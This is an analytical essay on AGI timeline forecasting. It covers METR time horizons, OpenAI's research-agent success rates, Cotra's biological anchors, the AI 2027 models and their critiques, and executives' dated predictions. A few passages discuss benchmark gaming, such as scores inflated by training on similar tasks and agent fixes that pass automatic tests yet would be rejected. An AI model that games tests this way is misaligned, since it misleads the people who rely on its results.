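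METR accepts much of this, and explains on its tracker page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR also wrote a reply to misinterpretations, listed in METR's *Notes* as "Clarifying limitations of time horizon". So Witkin's first objection applies less to METR's measurements than to people who read them as employment forecasts.

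His second objection is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR thinks their times are probably too long, because they lack the background of someone who does similar work every day. Counting only successful attempts could make the times too short on tasks that many people fail.

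If METR's human completion times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's true horizon would be half the published one. The doubling time would stay the same, and the forecast would move later by one doubling. An error that grows with the length of the task would be a bigger problem. If contractors work steadily on a one-hour task but lose time over a week-long one, the horizon will appear to grow faster than it does. This is hard to rule out because so few people were timed on the longest tasks.

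*How to game the METR plot* reproduces almost the same trend using only each model's overall success rate, the lengths of the tasks and a fixed steepness for the logistic curve, ignoring which tasks each model solved. A model could therefore fail the short tasks, solve the long ones and still get a similar horizon. In practice, models do better on short tasks, so the calculation doesn't show that the horizons are wrong, but it shows that much of the trend comes from rising scores on a particular collection of tasks. Developers can also raise those scores by training on similar tasks.

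*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement. Hours of human work are a natural unit, but going from one hour to two may require a different gain in ability from going from 100 to 200. A person who can manage a month-long project may need few new skills for a year-long one, in which case an AI's horizon could grow very suddenly. Alternatively, work lasting months might require an AI to learn on the job in ways that today's systems can't, and its horizon could stop growing well short of a year. An exponential curve has fitted the data well so far, but nobody has a theory that explains why the trend should continue.

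### Success in real research

Since September 2026, forecasters have been able to compare these horizons with agents' success rates on work that AI researchers give them. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates these rates by how much human work a task would require. The table below adds the horizons implied by a logistic curve through each month's two figures, taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

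| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in this table doubles about every five months, close to METR's recent pace, but the 80% horizon would take about nineteen months to double. The nineteen-month estimate is extremely uncertain because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under eight months.

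Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reaches a similar figure from OpenAI's more detailed data. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap there is widening too. Anthropic has released less detail, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October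 2026* (2026).

Naam's 33-fold gap is partly due to comparing OpenAI's 16-minute horizon on real work with an extrapolated horizon of nearly nine hours instead of a measured one. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by May was 3.1 hours, about twelve times OpenAI's figure. The true gap on METR's tasks may well be larger than twelvefold, because OpenAI's October models were newer than Mythos Preview.

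METR and OpenAI also measure hours differently. METR times people who are new to the task, while a researcher who knows the code may need far less time. Naam reports estimates of this difference as high as tenfold. That could explain most of a twelvefold gap, but it would leave more than a threefold difference unexplained in a 33-fold gap. METR also times people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI estimates how much human work each request would have taken.

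METR gives each model the same set of tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate to their agents. They may delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which lowers the success rate, or learn to avoid requests that tend to fail, which raises it. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents have become more useful to OpenAI, but it doesn't measure how fast they improved on a fixed set of tasks.

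METR had already found signs of the same gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on the benchmark, yet experienced programmers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI tools, even though many of their tasks took about an hour. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested that this was because reinforcement learning had made models better at work that a program can score than at other work. METR later had the maintainers of software projects judge agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, and they would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. At that rate, an agent must pass the tests nearly every time for half its work to be acceptable. Halving the success rate can therefore shorten a horizon by a very large factor.

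### The example again, from 16 minutes

The horizon must grow 7,500-fold, or double 12.9 times, to get from 16 minutes in October 2026 to 2,000 hours. That would take about 51 months at four months per doubling and 90 months at seven. It would get there in early 2031 or the spring of 2034, compared with 2029 or 2031 using METR's figure. Starting from Google's nine minutes would add only three months at the four-month doubling rate.

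Adjusting METR's hours gives a similar answer. If someone who knows the work is ten times as fast as METR's contractors, a year of that person's work counts as 20,000 hours on METR's scale. Reaching 20,000 hours from 3.1 takes 12.7 doublings, which at four months each would end in the summer of 2030. So the date can be quite early even if the gap between the benchmark and real work is large, as long as the gap stays the same size. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would overcome even a hundredfold difference in seven doublings.

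His claim that AI is improving more slowly at real work matters more. The 12.9 doublings would take about twenty years if each took nineteen months, as in the table, but a little over five years if each took five months, the pace of the 50% horizon. Both rates come from seven months of data or less, and OpenAI's figures are not yet enough to show which is closer to the truth.

### Tests of judgment

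OpenAI's results also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. Between August and October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, so a task's difficulty evidently depends on more than whether a program can check the result. The tasks may also differ in length.

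For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgment and bear on whether AI could take over AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks test abilities that a research director needs, such as telling a promising idea from a merely plausible one.

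Newer models do better at the design task. METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

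Rates of progress may also differ between these kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that tasks with less easily checked results may not have sped up in the same way. A forecaster who applies the four-month doubling time to all research assumes that these tasks have sped up too. Matt Putz, a contributor to METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore still lack both a present horizon and a doubling time for judgment to use in the extrapolation formula.

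## Forecasting models and their revisions: from biological anchors to AI 2027

Anyone who extends the time-horizon trend has to decide how long a horizon would count as general capability, and METR's data don't determine that length. Earlier forecasters took their target from biology by estimating how much computing the human brain does, and they predicted AGI for the year machines would match it. Later models added benchmark trends and estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development.

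### Matching the brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because researchers could compare its detection of edges and movement with the work of vision programs. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina, multiplied by ten thousand to cover the whole brain, and got 10¹³. He expected machines that powerful by 2010. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. His figure is 2,000 times Moravec's, a gap of 11 doublings, or about 16 years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

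Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure by 2002 and Kurzweil's by 2013. Both men were roughly right about hardware, but they estimated the computing power needed to run a mind and left out what it would take to find its program. Turing's storage estimate left this out too. In 1999, Moravec moved his date to 2040.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits this method with a surprisingly good record, because Kurzweil and Shane Legg were predicting around 2000, when few others would have, that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. That much praise is premature, since Moravec's first predicted date was wrong and the other two predictions match what some forecasters now expect rather than anything that has happened.

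### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Since nobody knew the amount, she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Reasoning | Weight |
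|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) does 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as the brain learns within seconds or minutes whether each action worked | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network has to wait hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network has to wait weeks or years | 15% |
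| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation done by nervous systems since they evolved, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |
| None of these | Even the anchors above are too low | 10% |

The horizon here is the time a system must wait for feedback, which is different from METR's time horizon. A system that must wait a thousand times as long for each piece of feedback needs about a thousand times as much computation to learn the same amount.

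Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached about 1% of American GDP. If algorithms also halve the computation needed every two and a half years, the three trends together give 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, which would close a gap of a hundred millionfold (26.6 doublings) in about 20 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so even at that pace their dates would be 43 years apart. Averaging over all the anchors gave a median of 2050.

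In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could bring about the rest. She also thought developers might reach that point largely through programming, where feedback comes quickly. Language models had learned more from short-horizon training than she had expected, so she gave the short-horizon anchor more weight. She also expected useful products to attract more investment.

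Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked this approach in December 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that the first AGI will too. He argued that a machine that works differently from a brain can need far more or far less of any resource, so forecasters can't infer its requirements from biological figures. He expected AGI to come from methods not yet invented, which would make the calculation for known methods irrelevant. He also noted that Moravec had already tried the same approach and failed.

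Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, replied that the report did not assume anyone would build AGI this way. If known methods would work with enough computation, a better method could only bring the date forward. On this reading, the report is an argument against people who think AGI is centuries away. The reply is a good one, but it turns the report's median into a date by which AGI should be affordable even without new ideas, which is later than the date to expect it. The reply also depends on the known methods working at all, which Cotra herself doubted to some extent. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about twenty times the 10²⁴ operations of the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and GPT-4 was not transformative in her sense.

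The growth rates mattered at least as much as the anchors. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used Cotra's method of setting the target and added AI's contribution to research. With his original settings, the median was 2040. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs moved the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

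### How the AI 2027 model got its dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a timelines model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that programs as well as a leading AI company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human programmer.

1. It started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months.
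2. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the ways METR's tasks are easier than real work, and Jurkovic chose six weeks.
3. In about 40% of simulations the doubling time stayed constant. In about as many, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.
4. The model added a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
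5. It then shortened the total, because AI would already be speeding up research along the way.

The other version, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and added time for each remaining difference between that benchmark and a programmer's job. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland distrusted them, so he put his own median at 2030.

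The assumption in step 3 does a great deal of work. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 0.9 times as long, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon before the end of 2029. The table shows the effect before steps 4 and 5, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

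| Starting horizon and target | Doublings | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to six weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to ten years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to ten years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target was about eighty times Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve this delays the date by only eight months. Starting from an AI that can do only 15 nanoseconds of work, which is effectively no AI, delays it by another eight months.

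### titotal's critique and the reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the code and published the formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). A Reddit user came up with the nanosecond test and ran it on the full simulation. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. titotal also objected that the 10% had no uncertainty range, although few other inputs affected the result as much.

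The case for acceleration rested on several arguments. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week, because a person who can manage a week's project needs few new skills for a longer one. This fits the 10% figure, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. titotal doubted the premise, arguing that an amateur with good tutorials can often do a week's programming but a year's project takes experience. Language models also have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Another argument was that METR's trend had been faster since 2024, but a one-off change to a faster constant rate would explain this equally well. A third was that companies now released models sooner after finishing them. Lifland dropped this argument after titotal showed that quicker releases would make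 progress look faster than it was.

The most interesting argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so any curve that leads to such an AI must eventually rise faster than an exponential. That may be right, but it doesn't show when the change would happen. The curve could stay exponential until the horizon reached ten years and bend only afterwards, too late to affect the forecast.

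Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted several mistakes, including a widely shared graph that did not match a typical run of the model, and paid titotal $500. They still thought acceleration was plausible, particularly at long horizons, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They agreed that much of the model was not based on data, but said that leaving out important factors for lack of data would be worse, and that nobody had a better model. An updated version gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They said that even someone who ruled out built-in acceleration should give that outcome more than a 10% chance.

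Other readers were similarly divided. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, defends using such models, but its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. titotal had the stronger argument about the curve. A forecaster may use judgment where data are missing, but a formula whose output barely changes with its starting point can't be using much information from the measurements. Lifland first expected the critique to change his dates little, but later added that it might change them significantly. By July his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

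### The rebuilt model of December 2025

The group's next version, the AI Futures Model, replaced the superhuman coder with an easier target, the automated coder. A leading AI company that had an automated coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model measures computation as "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation. It estimates from METR's trend how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then simulates how chips, researchers and AI's own work increase the supply.

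With the old target and Lifland's middle settings, the forecast date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke down this delay of roughly five years.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up of research from AI before the target | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | About 1 year |

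The largest item was partly a correction of errors. The old model had assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so an AI that doubled research effort would double the pace of progress indefinitely. It also had a bug in its estimate of how much AI would help between the present and the target date. The group said these modelling changes had affected its views more than new evidence had.

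Acceleration remained important to the forecast. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecast an automated coder in 2029. With a constant doubling time, it forecast one in 2034, or in 2030 if he used the recent doubling time of about four months.

An automated coder is also some way from AGI. The next stage in the model is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best people at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results. The stage after that is the group's version of AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls its modeling of the step from research ability to general ability very rough. It assumes that an AI able to do all AI research would soon fix its remaining weaknesses. Lifland's middle settings did not produce a runaway on research taste alone, because each doubling of research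 speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

### Eight years of medians

The AI Futures Project has published its two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, some of them reconstructed from old statements. Kokotajlo's early figures are inferred from the probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 figure refers to the point after which people could no longer change the outcome.

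| When | Kokotajlo | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | First recorded forecast |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None stated, but he had just joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and a slowdown in gains from larger training runs |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
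| November 2025 | 2030 | Events were running behind *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The new model |

| When | Lifland | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to Karnofsky's view, and suspicion that people in AI favour early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
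| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the AI 2027 model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Both versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to it, and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgment |

Kokotajlo made nearly all of the large changes to his AGI forecast before 2021. From then until January 2026 his median stayed between 2027 and 2030, so the wait he expected fell from about ten years to five. Lifland's forecasts changed more and depended more on other people's. He followed Karnofsky, then Cotra, then the people around him, and his own group's models did not become the main influence until late 2024.

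In 2026 the group mostly reported dates for the automated coder.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for the April change. METR had revised its task collection, and it had measured new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He based this cut on his impression of Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement of what an automated coder needs, and it brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. Both forecasters' AGI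 medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon as a guide to coding automation. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the target.

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extends the amount above 1:

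time left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months.

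The present uplift matters more, and nobody has measured it well. METR's later study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A starting value of 1.2 gives a forecast of spring 2029, while a starting value of 4 gives autumn 2027.

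The doubling time also rests mainly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. The excess over 1 therefore doubled every two months, or about every three and a half after the group allowed for an unusually strong model. Lifland and colleagues argue that employees' optimism doesn't distort this rate much unless that optimism has been growing. But if people always overstate their speed by a fifth, uplift really rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the excess doubled in little more than a month. Because the excess starts so close to zero, small errors in the first survey greatly change the estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo chose five months partly as a concession to colleagues who felt that progress was slower.

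The revenue method starts from the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to check and, unlike benchmark scores, comes from people paying for real work, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a revenue guess ten times too high or too low moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

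Kokotajlo found it striking that his estimates from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he chose the inputs for all three himself when he already believed that an automated coder was near. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift settings.

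The August forecasts also had wide ranges. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029 and an interval from January 2027 to January 2050. For these dates, the group assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as they technically could, which it had not made clear before.

### Grading AI 2027

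*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so its authors could compare it with what actually happened. In early 2026 they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put it at 70% to 90%. At three-quarters of the scenario's pace, an event placed 20 months after publication would take about 27 months (20 ÷ 0.75). On that basis they expected an automated coder in mid-2027.

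An average like this combines quantities with little in common. In the first grading, AI companies' revenue was at 80% of its predicted level, while the uplift of AI research was at only 17%. For a reader who cares about AI taking over research, the second figure was more informative than the average. Revenue later exceeded the prediction. The two gradings also covered different lists, because the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power were dropped in August as out of date.

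They acknowledged several errors in AI 2027. China had not merged its AI projects, American companies' security was worse than predicted, and public concern about AI had risen much less than expected. But AI 2027 correctly predicted that coding would become the centre of AI progress in early 2026, which is a better result than most forecasts since 1950 achieved.

### November 2026

The latest revision was the most abrupt. After METR reported that Anthropic was progressing at nearly twice its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of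 a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. If the current rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share of the increase makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), explains how this became "five months ahead" of *AI 2027*. The group used its model to reproduce the scenario's trend, which did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate as low as 1.3, in which case the same 80% share would make progress 1.24 times as fast as before.

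The group applied several methods to the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
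| A simple model by Davidson, if AI can speed up software research without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Employees' reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the matching simulations therefore discards over 96% of them and leaves those with unusually aggressive settings. This is correct if the model is sound and one of its unlikely cases occurred. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may match November for the wrong reasons and forecast 2027 badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

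In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the group should have revised its forecast months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress, and he worried that some people were now overreacting. Naam, by contrast, took OpenAI's figures for real research as evidence that the task lengths in *AI 2027* were far too optimistic. Both could be partly right, since AI that fails at many long tasks can still speed up the people who supervise it.

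### Sound updating, or a model that fits anything?

The AI critic Gary Marcus took the 2025 shift to later dates as proof that the forecast had never been grounded in sound analysis. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed AGI probably would not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median at the time was about 2030, which put the odds of AGI this decade close to even, and within five months he was moving his dates earlier again.

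Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. When a forecast gives the chance that something happens by a fixed date, the sum of the squared changes is a rough test of whether the forecaster changes it too much. For someone who updates correctly, this sum should average no more than p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. A forecaster who starts at 40%, drops to 20% and rises to 55% has a total of 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, below the limit of 0.24. One large reversal is therefore compatible with good reasoning, but repeated swings of that size would soon exceed the limit. Medians can also exaggerate how much a forecast has moved. Lifland's median moved two and a half years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, but on both dates he gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by about mid-2027.

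The best evidence for sound updating is that Kokotajlo said beforehand what would change his mind. In December 2025 he thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, but wrote that he would move his dates earlier if the trends continued or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. The trends continued, and he moved his dates earlier. The group also publishes its model with adjustable settings, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how much it matters. The earlier model's code was public too, which let a Reddit user run the nanosecond test.

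The record equally supports the complaint that the model constrains very little. In 2025 the authors moved the date by five years, mostly by changing the model's structure, and in 2026 they moved it back with new inputs, a lower requirement for the automated coder and finally a different set of methods. Three people using the same model in August had medians more than two years apart. When so many inputs come from judgment, the output largely reflects that judgment, worked out consistently. Working it out has some value, because it exposed the error about diminishing returns, which nobody would have found in a bare statement of "around 2027". But it doesn't make the date much more reliable than the judgment of the forecasters who chose the inputs.

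The November forecast is easier to test than most because it depends on a rate of progress that METR or others can measure again within months. If AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 and its contribution is still growing, that figure should be clearly higher by the middle of 2027. If it has stayed level or fallen by then, the main reason for the group's latest revision will no longer hold.

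## The laboratories' own dates and measurements

METR could measure Anthropic's progress only because the company gave METR's staff access. Developers usually keep such evidence private, including test scores for unreleased models, records of the computation that went into each one, and forecasts of how the next will perform. Company leaders can draw on this evidence when they say that AGI is a few years away, but they rarely explain how they reached that estimate. Outsiders therefore have to judge these statements by how accurate earlier ones were and by the few outside checks developers have allowed.

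### Dated predictions and their results

The table below lists predictions by four company leaders. Musk made his in a *New York Times* interview in 2020, on Twitter (now X) in 2022 and 2024, and at Davos in 2026. Amodei's come from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, and Anthropic's submission to the White House that month. Altman published his on his blog, except for the last, which he posted on X. Hassabis made his at a *Wall Street Journal* event in 2023 and a press briefing in 2025.

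| Made | By | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Musk | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years from now" | July 2025 | Wrong |
| May 2022 | Musk | "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (2029) | 2029 | Not due |
| March 2024 | Musk | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| January 2026 | Musk | AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and "no later than next year" | 2026 or 2027 | He says it has happened, others disagree |
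| August 2023 | Amodei | In an hour's talk, "basically like a generally well educated human", in "two or three years" | August 2026 | Roughly right, though he named no test |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Late |
| March 2025 | Amodei | In twelve months AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Wrong |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not due |
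| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days" | 2030 or later | Not due |
| January 2025 | Altman | In 2025 agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Right about agents, doubtful about output |
| June 2025 | Altman | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Right |
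| October 2025 | Altman | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | AGI "a few years, maybe within a decade away" | 2033 | Not due |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | Missing abilities to emerge "over the next five to 10 years" as AI moves towards AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Not due |

Amodei's prediction about code is the most useful one to score because it was specific and due soon, although he didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. But according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Either he was describing particular teams, he was counting differently, or he was wrong about his own company. He was still right about the direction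 and scale of the change, since the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

The share of code that AI writes also overstates how much of an engineer's job AI does. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

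Musk's predicted date moved from 2025 to 2029, back to 2025, and then to 2026 or 2027. His target also varied between "AGI" and AI "smarter than any single human". Both of his predictions that have clearly come due failed, and he made the second less than two years before its deadline. Hassabis has been more cautious, and none of his predictions has come due. By 2026, Tom's Guide was reporting that he thought human-level AI could arrive by 2028, near the early end of his 2023 range.

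Todd argues that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and that they were only slightly so. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months would happen in six to eighteen. Amodei's 90% fits, at least at Anthropic, since the rule allows until September 2026 and the company was past 80% in May. The rule is harder to test on longer forecasts because it allows so much time. Tripling Musk's five years gives him until 2035, and tripling the time he allowed in March 2024 gives him until 2029. Todd was also judging the leaders over 18 months of unusually fast progress. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as they expected, which is longer than his rule allows.

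The leaders' predictions about what models would be able to do were more accurate than their predictions about what businesses would gain from them. The "novel insights" Altman predicted had arrived by May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Agents were also in use by the end of 2025, and 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI, compared with the 4% that most forecasters on Todd's panel had expected. This shows quick adoption, but is far from showing that agents had materially changed what companies produce.

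### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

Altman's prediction of a research intern was both a forecast and a company target. In October 2025 he announced two internal goals, the intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added that OpenAI might "totally fail".

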